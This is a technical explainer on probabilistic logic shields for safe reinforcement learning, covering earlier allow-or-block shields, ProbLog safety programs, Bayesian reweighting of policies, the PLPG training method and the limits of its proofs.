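# Probabilistic logic shields for safe reinforcement learning

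## What is a shield, and why make it probabilistic?

A probabilistic logic shield is a safety component for artificial agents that learn by trial and error. It combines a few hand-written rules about danger with the agent's sensor readings to compute how likely each available action is to be safe, then lowers the probability of the riskier actions in proportion to their estimated danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as an alternative to earlier shields, which either allow an action or block it. The earlier shields grew out of formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to show that a system meets its specification.

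### Reinforcement learning and its risks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A delivery drone might earn a point for reaching its target, lose a little for every second in the air and lose a lot for hitting a building.

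The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. For example, a drone beside a wall might fly north with probability 0.7, hover with probability 0.2 and fly east with probability 0.1. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities, often directly from a camera image, and training adjusts the network so that actions that lead to high reward become more likely.

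The standard mathematical model of this setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S and A are the sets of states and actions. T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s,a,s′) is the reward for that transition. The process is called "Markov" because the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. It usually starts without knowing T or R and has to learn about them by acting.

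A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those actions may cause crashes. Subtracting reward whenever something goes wrong helps but does not guarantee safety. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is true even after training, when the agent simply does what it has found to be best. In one of the survey's demonstrations, a drone delivers packages on a grid while a second drone tries to collide with it. An agent without a shield, which lost reward for each violation, eventually learned to avoid the second drone and ended with about the same reward as a shielded agent, but it accumulated violations while learning. The shielded agent had no violations and learned the task in a fraction of the time.

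### Shields that allow or block

A shield sits between the agent and the environment and intervenes when an action would be unsafe. Engineers had already attached shields to other kinds of reactive system when *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents. The method constructs a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold over time, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that records what could happen after each action, but not how likely each outcome is.

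An algorithm then combines the two into a game between the agent and an adversarial environment. It computes the winning region, the set of positions from which the agent can avoid a breach forever, whatever the environment does. One way to do this is to start with the set of unsafe positions, add every position from which the environment can force the agent into the set, and repeat until there are no more to add. The positions left outside the set form the winning region. The shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent in this region.

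The worked example in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second and, while the inlet valve is open, flows in at between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve, once switched, must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, so it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level; the shield does not need that information. The game for this tank has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve whenever the level is above 93 litres. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second, with nothing flowing out, would bring the level to 100, and the agent would not be allowed to close the valve in time. A monitor that reacted only to an imminent overflow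 would therefore act too late.

Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield in one of two places. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses and gives it a list of safe actions to pick from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent proposes an action, and either lets it through or substitutes a safe one. A post-posed shield works even with an agent whose policy is already fixed. During learning, a replaced proposal earns no reward of its own, so the agent can assign it either a punishment or the reward the substitute earned. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

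With this machinery, the designer can prove that the agent never violates the specification, however badly it has learned so far, and that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. Both proofs hold only while the real environment stays within the abstraction. Another drawback is that worst-case reasoning gives rare events the same weight as common ones. If nearby aircraft may behave in any way at all, a drone can hardly rule out every collision, and a shield that requires certainty may have no safe action left to allow.

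### Thresholds on risk

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues used probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. They had circulated the method in 2018 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They control one agent among several others that move on their own, such as the ghosts in the arcade game Pac-Man. They first watch the others in small arenas and count how often they make each move, given roughly where the agent is. They use these frequencies to build an MDP that contains only what matters for safety. A model checker, a program that computes properties of such a model from its states and transitions, then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state after each action.

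Call that probability val(a). It is the smallest one achievable after action a, which means that it assumes the safest possible behaviour from then on. Call the lowest val among the actions available in the present state optval. With a number δ between 0 and 1, the shield permits the actions in the set

{ a : δ · val(a) ≤ optval }

and blocks the rest. At δ = 1 only the safest action or actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

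Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forklift at a warehouse crossing can wait, turn left or drive straight on, with collision probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. With δ = 0.5, the shield keeps the left turn because 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, which is below the lowest probability, 0.02. It blocks driving straight on because 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, which is above it. The shield therefore allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, here 0.04. With δ = 0.1, it would allow up to ten times the lowest risk, and all three actions would remain.

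The introduction to the 2018 paper describes the threshold as a limit on how much an action may increase the risk, which sounds like a difference between two probabilities, but the definition uses a ratio. The two behave quite differently at the extremes. If every risk at the crossing were eight times higher, the truck could still turn left at a collision probability of 0.24, because waiting would carry a risk of 0.16 and the ratio would be unchanged. If waiting carried no risk, any δ above zero would block every action that carried some risk, however small. An advantage of the ratio is that the safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move. Jansen and colleagues also consider a fixed cap on risk, and note that it can block every action.

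δ also does not give the probability of an accident over a whole run. val(a) is calculated as if the agent will act safely afterwards, so the agent can keep choosing actions that each pass the test and still build up a high overall risk, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge.

In their experiments, the shield looked ten steps ahead. The safety model for the classic Pac-Man maze had about 10¹² states, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game with its dots and scores, but they still had to split the computation into many smaller pieces. The computation for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core. Over 300 training episodes on a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, it raised the share from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield. It scored far more points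 with the shield, but looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

### What these shields take for granted

All of this requires a model of the dynamics that affect safety, which someone has to write down or estimate from data. The guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

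The shield also needs to know which state the agent is in, described in the model's terms, such as a ghost two cells to the left or a water level between 1 and 99 litres. A simulator provides these facts directly. In a car, something must turn the camera's pixels into "obstacle ahead" before any rule about obstacles can apply. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield can ensure that the agent never enters a state marked "collision", but not that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Shields for partly observable environments exist, and they can stay safe by permitting fewer actions, though the computations are hard and in general undecidable.

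*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) applied shielding to agents that learn from images. Its method, usually called VSRL (verifiably safe reinforcement learning), later became the Leuven group's main point of comparison. In the version Yang and colleagues set up for their own tests, the policy network and the shield receive the same image. Pre-trained neural networks serve as the shield's sensors and give probabilities for facts such as "fire in the cell above". Formal verification needs definite facts, so the set-up rounds each probability to 0 or 1. The agent then draws actions from its policy until the shield accepts one, which is the simplest form of rejection-based shielding.

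### Two complaints from Leuven

Yang and colleagues' first objection is to that rounding. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid world has a fire sensor for each of the four neighbouring cells. The sensors read 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which round to 1, 0, 0 and 0. The shield then treats the cell with a 40% chance of fire exactly like the cells with a 10% chance, as if all three were certainly free of fire. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), an article for non-specialists, Yang makes the same point about driving, saying that a car should brake harder when it is 90% sure of a pedestrian than when it is 10% sure.

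Yang and colleagues say that current approaches treat an action as either safe or unsafe in a given state. This is only partly true of Jansen's shields, which compute degrees of risk. But those shields only account for uncertainty about the future, such as where the ghosts will go next. They treat the ghosts' current positions as known, which ignores any uncertainty in the sensor readings. Their final decision is also binary, because they apply a threshold to the risk. At the warehouse crossing above, an action with a risk of 0.039 would stay fully available, while one with a risk of 0.041 would be blocked.

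The second complaint is that a resampling shield can impair learning. The agent isn't told which of its proposals the shield rejected, and it updates its policy as if the accepted actions had come straight from that policy. This mismatch can keep it from ever reaching the best safe behaviour. Like the first complaint, this one doesn't apply to all shields. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' variants penalises rejected proposals, so the agent is told about them, and a preemptive shield shows the agent its permitted actions before it chooses. The complaint does apply to VSRL and similar methods that filter the actions of a neural policy, which are also the methods that matter for image inputs.

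Yang and her co-authors Giuseppe Marra, Gavin Rens and Luc De Raedt developed their approach at KU Leuven, and it won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI 2023, a leading general conference on artificial intelligence. They keep the sensor probabilities as they are, treat the safety of an action as a probability too, and apply the result to the whole policy at once instead of judging single actions. They also cite as an advantage that their shield doesn't need a full model of the MDP, which they say Jansen's and Hunt's methods require. This overstates the difference from Jansen's shields, which need only the safety-relevant fragment of the MDP. Still, a few rules about obstacles and crashes are a much smaller requirement than a model of how every ghost in the maze moves.

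The Leuven shield gives up the strict allow-or-block decision that the older proofs depend on. It makes an action with a 28% chance of being safe less likely, but does not rule it out. Other researchers have kept extending formal guarantees to uncertain environments, most recently in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

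## How does a logic program make a policy safer?

The Leuven shield computes how likely each action is to be safe with a short program in ProbLog, a language that adds probabilities to the logic programming language Prolog. Luc De Raedt, one of the shield's four designers, introduced ProbLog in 2007 with Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen.

### Facts, rules and possible worlds

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules. A fact is something the program takes to be true, such as `person(john)`. A rule, or clause, has a head and a body separated by `:-`, which means "if". The rule `alarm :- burglary` makes `alarm` true whenever `burglary` is true. A comma in the body means "and", and `\+` means "not". If several rules have the same head, the head is true when the body of any one of them is true.

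In ProbLog, a fact can carry a probability. The line `0.1::burglary` makes `burglary` true with probability 0.1. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013) give a textbook example in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*. A burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake has probability 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. John is able to hear the alarm with probability 0.7, and he calls if it goes off and he can hear it.

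A program like this describes a set of possible worlds. Each world is built by choosing whether each probabilistic fact is true, then applying the rules to find out what else is true. Three probabilistic facts give 2³ = 8 worlds. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its choices. For example, the world where there is a burglary, there is no earthquake and John can hear the alarm has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. In that world, the rules imply that the alarm goes off and John calls. Anything that no fact or rule makes true counts as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. The choices must determine whether every statement is true or false, which rules out circular definitions such as `safe :- \+ safe`.

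The probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. John calls in three of the eight worlds, and their probabilities (0.014, 0.056 and 0.126) add up to 0.196.

Now suppose that John has called. This evidence eliminates the other five worlds. Dividing the probabilities of the remaining three by 0.196 makes them add up to one again. There is a burglary in two of the three, so the probability of a burglary is now (0.014 + 0.056) / 0.196 = 0.357, up from 0.1. This operation is called conditioning, and the shield uses it to change a policy.

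Shield programs also use annotated disjunctions. An annotated disjunction lists several options with their probabilities, and at most one of the options is true. ProbLog's documentation models the throw of a die with one, giving each of the six outcomes a probability of 1/6. If the probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder is the probability that none of the options is true.

The other construct is a rule with a probability, such as `0.9::alarm :- burglary`, which means that a burglary sets off the alarm nine times out of ten. ProbLog's *Semantics of Rules with Probabilities*, a tutorial from KU Leuven, explains that this is shorthand for an ordinary rule with an extra condition in its body. That condition is a hidden probabilistic fact, here with probability 0.9, that is independent of everything else.

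If the rule contains variables, each combination of their values has its own hidden fact, which can lead to probabilities the programmer didn't intend. In one of the tutorial's examples, a ball is red with probability 0.7 for each game in which it was used, so a ball used in three games is red with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. Similarly, if a safety rule gave a 0.9 chance of a crash for each camera that sees the obstacle, a second camera would raise the computed chance to 0.99, even though the actual danger would be the same.

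### The three parts of a shield program

A shield program contains the agent's policy, its sensor readings and the safety rules. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that faces a red light and has another vehicle to its right. The car can do nothing, accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. With slightly different names, their program is:

```
% policy
0.1::act(nothing); 0.5::act(accelerate); 0.1::act(brake);
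0.1::act(left); 0.2::act(right).

% sensors
0.8::obstacle(front).
0.2::obstacle(left).
0.5::obstacle(right).

% safety rules
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), act(accelerate).
0.4::crash :- obstacle(left), act(left).
0.4::crash :- obstacle(right), act(right).
safe :- \+ crash.
```

The policy is an annotated disjunction whose probabilities add up to one, so the car takes exactly one action in every world. The sensor readings are ordinary probabilistic facts. In a working shield, one neural network supplies the policy's probabilities and another supplies the sensors', and both change at every step. The rules stay the same, so ProbLog can compile the program once and reuse the result. The sensors only need to detect what the rules use. The program doesn't include the other car's colour, for instance, although the image given to the policy network may still show it.

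Under the closed-world assumption, a shield program assigns probability zero to any danger the designer forgets to write down. Here, no rule connects doing nothing with a crash, so the program treats doing nothing as perfectly safe, even though there is probably an obstacle ahead. If the car were already rolling towards the red light, the program would need another rule.

The rules don't have to contain probabilities. In the program for Car Racing, one of Yang and colleagues' test games, the car ends up in the grass if there is grass on exactly one side and the car either turns towards that side or accelerates. All the uncertainty comes from the sensors. However, treating the facts as independent can give the wrong probability. Suppose the sensors report grass with probability 0.5 on each side. The program then gives a left turn a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of ending in the grass. But if exactly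 one side has grass, and each side is equally likely, the correct probability is 0.5. A designer can add rules to express such a connection between facts. The independence assumption makes no difference in the driving example, because each crash rule depends on a single obstacle.

The design has changed little since 2023. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three parts for an agent that moves through a simulated city. Its rules define a move as unsafe if it leads into a military zone or a cell with a pedestrian, and an extra rule defines stopping as safe in every situation.

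Yang and colleagues say that a Bayesian network, a more common way of representing dependent probabilities, could replace ProbLog. They find ProbLog convenient for describing actions and their effects, and its programs are differentiable, which training requires.

### From action safety to a new policy

The action safety P(safe|s,a) is the probability of `safe` given that the agent takes action a in state s. If the car accelerates, it crashes when there is an obstacle in front and the hidden fact of the first crash rule is true. Both are true with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the action safety of accelerating is 0.28. For turning left it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, and for turning right it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Doing nothing and braking both have an action safety of 1.

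The policy safety is the average of these values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action:

P_π(safe|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · P(safe|s,a)

For the car, this is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.592. If the car drew its next action from the base policy, it would have a 41% chance of crashing, according to the program.

The shield then multiplies the probability of each action by its action safety and divides by the policy safety:

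π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s,a) / P_π(safe|s)

The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

| Action | Base policy π | Action safety | Action safety ÷ 0.592 | Shielded policy π⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 1.69 | 0.169 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.236 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 1.69 | 0.169 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.55 | 0.155 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.35 | 0.270 |

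The shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.24. But it raises the probability of turning right, which has a 20% chance of ending in a crash and is now the car's most probable action. The shield raises the probability of every action that is safer than the base policy's average, and this average is low because the base policy accelerates so often. Whether an action gains or loses probability therefore depends on what else the policy was likely to do. If the base policy did nothing half the time and accelerated only a tenth of the time, the policy safety would be 0.88, and the shield would lower the probability of turning right from 0.2 to 0.18.

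The formula is Bayes' rule. It uses `safe` as evidence to update the probability of each action, just as the alarm example used John's call to update the probability of a burglary. π⁺(a|s) is therefore the probability of action a given that the outcome is safe. Ascari and colleagues describe the method as conditioning the policy on safety. The same program gives all three quantities. The probability of `safe` is 0.28 given `act(accelerate)` and 0.592 without evidence, and the probability of `act(accelerate)` given `safe` is 0.24.

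### How much risk remains

AIhub's article on the method derives the new policy in this example but does not compute its safety. Averaging the action safeties again, now weighted by the shielded probabilities, gives about 0.763, so the shield reduces the estimated chance of a crash from 41% to 24%. Acceleration still accounts for almost three quarters of the remaining risk.

A policy conditioned on safety can still be very unsafe. To see why, suppose the shield runs a simulation in which it draws an action from the base policy, then draws the obstacles and the hidden facts of the rules. If the result is a crash, it discards all the draws and starts again. It keeps the first action whose simulated outcome is safe. Actions chosen this way follow exactly the shielded policy π⁺, but some of them were safe only because the simulated road happened to be clear, and the real road may not be.

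In this program too, conditioning on `safe` changes the probabilities of the obstacles as well as those of the actions. The probability of an obstacle in front drops from 0.8 to 0.68. The shield uses only the new action probabilities, and the chance of an obstacle in front is still 0.8 when the car acts.

The formula also has little effect when all the risks are small. In the forklift example, waiting, turning left and driving straight on have collision probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. The shield compares the chances of staying safe, which are nearly equal at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90. If the base policy chooses each action a third of the time, the shield lowers the probability of driving straight on from 0.333 to 0.316 and the overall chance of a collision from 5% to 4.9%. Jansen and colleagues' shield compares the chances of a collision instead, which is why it blocked driving straight on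 at δ = 0.5. An agent that makes thousands of decisions, each with a small risk, would get very little protection from the reweighting alone.

The reweighting formula also has no setting like δ to make it stricter, because Bayes' rule fixes how much probability each action loses. A designer who wants more caution could square the action safeties before reweighting, which amounts to requiring two safe outcomes in a row. In the driving example, this would lower the probability of accelerating to 0.09 and raise the estimated safety to 0.87. Yang and colleagues leave the formula unchanged and add a penalty for risk during training.

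### Why the estimate cannot get worse

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the base policy in every state. A small change to their short proof also shows how much safer the shielded policy is.

Fix a state, write p(a) for the action safety of a, and write m for the policy safety, which is the average of p(a) under π. Assume that m is greater than zero. The safety of the shielded policy is then

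Σₐ π⁺(a) · p(a) = Σₐ π(a) · p(a)² / m

The sum on the right is an average of squares. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the sum is at least m². Dividing it by m gives at least m, which is the safety of the base policy.

Yang and colleagues get this step from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions. For squares, the difference between the two sides is the variance v, which measures how far the action safeties spread around their average:

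v = Σₐ π(a) · (p(a) − m)² = Σₐ π(a) · p(a)² − m²

The sum of squares is therefore m² + v, and the safety of the shielded policy is

(m² + v) / m = m + v/m

The gain in safety is the variance of action safety under the base policy, divided by that policy's safety, m. For the car, the average squared action safety is 0.4518 and m² is 0.3505, so the variance is 0.1014. Dividing this by 0.592, the value of m, gives a gain of 0.171, which raises the safety from 0.592 to 0.763.

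The shielded policy is sometimes only as safe as the original, although Yang and colleagues describe it as "always safer". This happens when every action the policy might take is equally safe. That is harmless if none of the actions is dangerous, but the shield would also leave the policy unchanged if every action had a 72% chance of ending in a crash. Under the Car Racing rules, if there is certainly grass on both sides, neither condition for ending up in the grass holds, so all five actions count as perfectly safe and the shield does nothing.

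The gain is also zero if the policy always takes the same action. A car that accelerates with probability 1 will still do so after shielding, because the shield can only move probability among actions that already have nonzero probability. Neural policies rarely reach a probability of exactly 1, but they can get close, and the shield then has little effect even if the action is dangerous. If the base policy accelerates with probability 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other four actions, the shielded policy accelerates with probability 0.97, and the estimated safety only rises from 0.29 to 0.30.

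If every action that the policy might choose has an action safety of zero, the policy safety is also zero and the formula divides by zero. The implementer has to specify separately what the agent does in that case. Ascari and colleagues' rule that stopping is always safe avoids the problem as long as the policy gives stopping some probability, but the rule assumes that nobody walks into a stationary agent.

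The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, and to the safety model's estimate rather than actual violations. It compares the two policies in the same state, but an agent that acts differently will reach different states later, and these may be more dangerous.

### Rejection as a special case

A rejection-based shield is a special case of the same formula, in which every action's safety is either 0 or 1. The shield removes the unsafe actions and divides the probabilities of the safe ones by their total, q. For example, if the base policy chooses safe actions 60% of the time, each safe action becomes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as likely. The base policy's safety is q and the variance is q(1 − q), so the gain is 1 − q and the shielded policy's safety is 1.

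A shield that keeps drawing actions until it finds a safe one gives the same probabilities as Yang and colleagues' formula, but it needs 1/q draws on average, where q is the probability that a proposed action is safe. If only one proposal in a hundred is safe, that means about a hundred draws. Yang and colleagues criticise this approach as inefficient, and their formula gives the new policy directly.

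The two kinds of shield therefore choose actions differently only when the safety model contains uncertainty. In Ascari and colleagues' experiments, the sensors have no noise and the rules contain no probabilities, so their one-step shield assigns every action a safety of 0 or 1. It filters actions as a rejection-based shield does, although training through it may still work differently.

When sensor readings are uncertain, reweighting actions can be less safe than rejecting them, even as measured by the probabilistic program. Suppose a rejection-based shield rounds the car's sensor readings and treats the crash rules as certain. It rounds the 0.8 probability of an obstacle in front up to 1, so it rejects acceleration. Even if it rounds the 0.5 probability of an obstacle on the right down to 0 and allows the right turn, the remaining actions have an average safety of 0.904 under the original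 program. The probabilistic shield reached only 0.763 because it left some probability on accelerating.

Rounding does worse when the readings are just below one half. If the obstacles in front and on the right both had probability 0.49, the rejection-based shield would round them to 0 and let the car accelerate half the time, as before. The probabilistic shield would still lower the probability of accelerating to 0.38.

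## How does an agent learn through the shield?

While an agent is learning, its base policy keeps changing, and the shield affects which actions it learns from. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a training method, called probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), to go with their shield.

### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method lets the agent act for a while, then adjusts the parameters θ of its neural network in the direction that most increases the expected return J(θ), the discounted sum of rewards. The standard formula for this direction is

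∇J(θ) = E_π [ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action taken at step t more likely. Ψₜ estimates how good the results were after that action, so actions followed by good results become more likely and those followed by bad results become less likely. E_π is an average over runs in which the agent draws its actions from π, the same policy that appears in the logarithm.

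A policy network usually gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. If the agent takes the first one and receives a return of 1, the gradient is 0.75 for that action's score and −0.25 for each of the others.

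Many algorithms subtract a baseline from the return, usually the return expected from the current state. Ψₜ is then positive only if the action did better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Yang and colleagues used for all their agents, does this and limits how far the policy can move in one update.

### Updating the wrong policy

Yang and colleagues' second complaint about rejection-based shields was that the agent draws its actions from the shielded policy π⁺ but updates the base policy π. The formula for this mismatched update is

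E_π⁺ [ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Suppose a car can only accelerate or brake, the shield rejects accelerating, and braking has a return of −1. The car brakes whatever the base policy proposes, so changing the policy can't affect the return and the correct gradient is zero. But the formula above multiplies ∇log π(brake) by the negative return, which makes the base policy less likely to brake. If the policy starts at 50% braking and each update adds the full gradient to the policy's action scores, its probability of braking falls to 27% after one update and 8% after two. The shielded car still brakes, but the shield now needs about 13 draws on average to find an acceptable action. Without the shield, the car would accelerate 92% of the time.

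If the shield permits more than one action, the car's actual behaviour can suffer too. Suppose the shield also allows a left turn with a return of −3. The best safe policy is still to always brake. If the three actions start out equally likely and the updates are small, the base policy again shifts nearly all its probability to accelerating. After that, each update lowers the score of the executed action by roughly the size of its loss. Braking loses 1 each time and turning left loses 3, so their scores fall at the same average rate when the car brakes three times as often as it turns. The car therefore settles at 75% braking and 25% turning left instead of always braking.

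Yang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of off-policy learning, in which an agent acts according to one policy and updates another. Such a method can converge to an optimal policy only if the acting policy, π⁺, can take every action that the updated policy, π, can take, so π⁺(a|s) > 0 whenever π(a|s) > 0. Rejecting an action breaks this condition because the base policy, π, may propose the action but the agent never executes it.

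The harm depends on the baseline, however. For a permitted action, π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s)/q, where q is the probability that the base policy proposes a permitted action. It follows that

∇log π(a|s) = ∇log π⁺(a|s) + ∇log q

The first term on the right is the correct one. The second makes the base policy propose permitted actions more often after good results and less often after bad ones. All the results in the car example were bad, but if every return were 10 points higher, the same updates would teach the car to propose permitted actions, and the mismatch would fade. If the algorithm subtracts an exact baseline, good and bad results balance out and the extra term averages to zero. PPO's baseline is only an estimate, and the extra term still adds noise. PPO would also measure how far π has moved, although π⁺ is the policy that acts. The mismatch is therefore a problem for PPO, but a smaller one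 than the examples with raw returns suggest.

### Putting the shielded policy into the gradient

PLPG removes the mismatch by using π⁺ in both places:

E_π⁺ [ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇log π⁺(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Yang and colleagues call this the shielded policy gradient. It requires a differentiable shield, meaning that a small change in the base policy must produce a small, computable change in the shielded policy. ProbLog compiles the safety program into a circuit of additions and multiplications, so the training software can pass gradients through it as it does through a layer of the neural network.

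The reweighting formula makes the result simple. Yang and colleagues keep the pre-trained sensor networks fixed, so the action safety doesn't depend on θ, which leaves

∇log π⁺(a|s) = ∇log π(a|s) − ∇log P_π(safe|s)

The second term is the correction that the mismatched update leaves out. For a softmax policy, applying the shield is equivalent to adding log P(safe|s,a) to each action's score. An action with a safety probability of 1 keeps its score, while the score of an action with a safety probability of 0.28 drops by 1.27.

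### Why reweighting alone can still reward risky actions

If accelerating has a 28% probability of being safe and is often rewarded, the shield makes the agent less likely to accelerate, but the agent still sometimes does. The shielded policy gradient then reinforces accelerating like any other rewarding action.

The base policy can learn to cancel out the shield. Adding 1.27 points to the network's score for accelerating restores the original odds of accelerating rather than braking. A base policy that accelerates 97% of the time and brakes 3% of the time then gives a shielded policy that accelerates 90% of the time. As long as no action has a safety of exactly zero, a flexible enough network can produce any shielded policy this way. The policy with the highest return is then the same with or without the shield, although the shield still makes risky actions rarer early in training.

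This would matter less if every violation lowered the reward enough to discourage it. In Yang and colleagues' Car Racing game, the car earns a small reward for following the track, but driving on the grass carries no penalty unless the car leaves the map. The reward alone may therefore not teach the agent to avoid the grass, which is the safety constraint.

### The safety loss

Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss:

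L = −log P_π⁺(safe|s)

P_π⁺(safe|s) is the policy safety of the shielded policy, so the loss measures the risk that remains after reweighting. A perfectly safe policy has a loss of zero. In the driving example, the shielded policy's safety of 0.763 gives a loss of 0.27, while a safety of 0.1 would give a loss of 2.3. The safety coefficient α sets how much this loss counts relative to the return.

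Reducing the loss means increasing log P_π⁺(safe|s). For a softmax policy, the gradient of this quantity with respect to the score of action a is

π⁺(a|s) · (P(safe|s,a) − P_π⁺(safe|s)) / P_π⁺(safe|s)

The score rises if the action is safer than the shielded policy's average and falls if it is riskier. The driving example gives these values:

| Action | Action safety | Shielded policy π⁺ | Safety gradient for the score |
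|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.169 | +0.052 |
| Accelerate | 0.28 | 0.236 | −0.150 |
| Brake | 1 | 0.169 | +0.052 |
| Turn left | 0.92 | 0.155 | +0.032 |
| Turn right | 0.8 | 0.270 | +0.013 |

The car takes only one of these actions, but the update adjusts all five scores. PLPG's circuit computes the safety of every available action, so an agent can learn about actions it has never taken. For example, the car can learn to avoid accelerating towards an obstacle without having a crash. But it learns from the safety model's estimates, so an error in the rules or sensors would carry over into the policy.

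The gradient, like the shield itself, is weak when the base policy accelerates with probability 0.99. The gradient for accelerating is then only −0.07, less than half the size of the value in the table, because the average safety is almost as low as the safety of accelerating.

α sets a price on risk but no upper limit. Suppose the car makes a single choice between braking, which is perfectly safe, and accelerating, which is 28% safe but has a higher average return even after counting the crashes. With α = 1, the best policy under the combined objective never accelerates if the extra return is below 0.72. It always accelerates if the extra return is above 2.57, and mixes the two actions in between. The same α can therefore be strict in one task and lenient in another, depending on the scale of the rewards.

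The safety loss also doesn't account for how the agent reached a dangerous state. It adjusts the choice of action in each state the agent visits, but it doesn't reinforce earlier actions that kept the agent out of states where every action is risky. The agent can learn to avoid those states only from the return, unless the safety rules themselves cover risks further ahead.

### The sign of the safety term

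The full PLPG formula, with the sign that the method needs, is

∇J(θ) = E_π⁺ [ Σₜ ( Ψₜ ∇log π⁺(aₜ|sₜ) + α ∇log P_π⁺(safe|sₜ) ) ]

Yang and colleagues put a minus sign in front of α in both the preprint and the published version of their paper. Both versions present the formula as the gradient of J(θ), which the agent tries to increase, so following it with the minus sign would make the policy less safe. In the table above, it would raise the score for accelerating. They say they want to maximise a combination of safety and return, so the sign must be plus. The minus sign would be right in a loss that the algorithm minimises, provided the return term was also negated.

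In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) adapt the method to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. They include −α log P_π⁺(safe|s) in a loss that is minimised, so the minus sign is correct. The misprint probably didn't affect Yang and colleagues' experiments, because their agents had fewer violations with a moderate α than with none.

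### What the convergence proof covers

Yang and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that PLPG converges to an optimal policy "given perfect safety information in all states". With perfect information, every action has a safety of either 0 or 1, so the shielded policy π⁺ is perfectly safe, and the safety loss and its gradient are zero. This leaves the ordinary policy gradient formula with π⁺ in place of π, and they appeal to the policy gradient theorem, the result behind that formula.

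The proposition thus applies only when the shield faces no uncertainty. Perfect sensors don't guarantee this, although the paper uses the two conditions interchangeably. In the driving program, even if the car knew for certain that an obstacle was ahead, accelerating would have a safety of 0.1 and the safety loss would not reach zero. The argument also requires every state to have at least one safe action to which the base policy gives some probability.

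Even under these conditions, "optimal" is too strong for neural policies. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which the expected return increases. An algorithm that follows that direction in small enough steps can still stop at a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would do better. Chatterji and Acar are more careful about their Q-learning version. They claim convergence only when the agent stores its values in a table or computes them with a linear function, and describe global convergence for neural Q-networks as unsolved.

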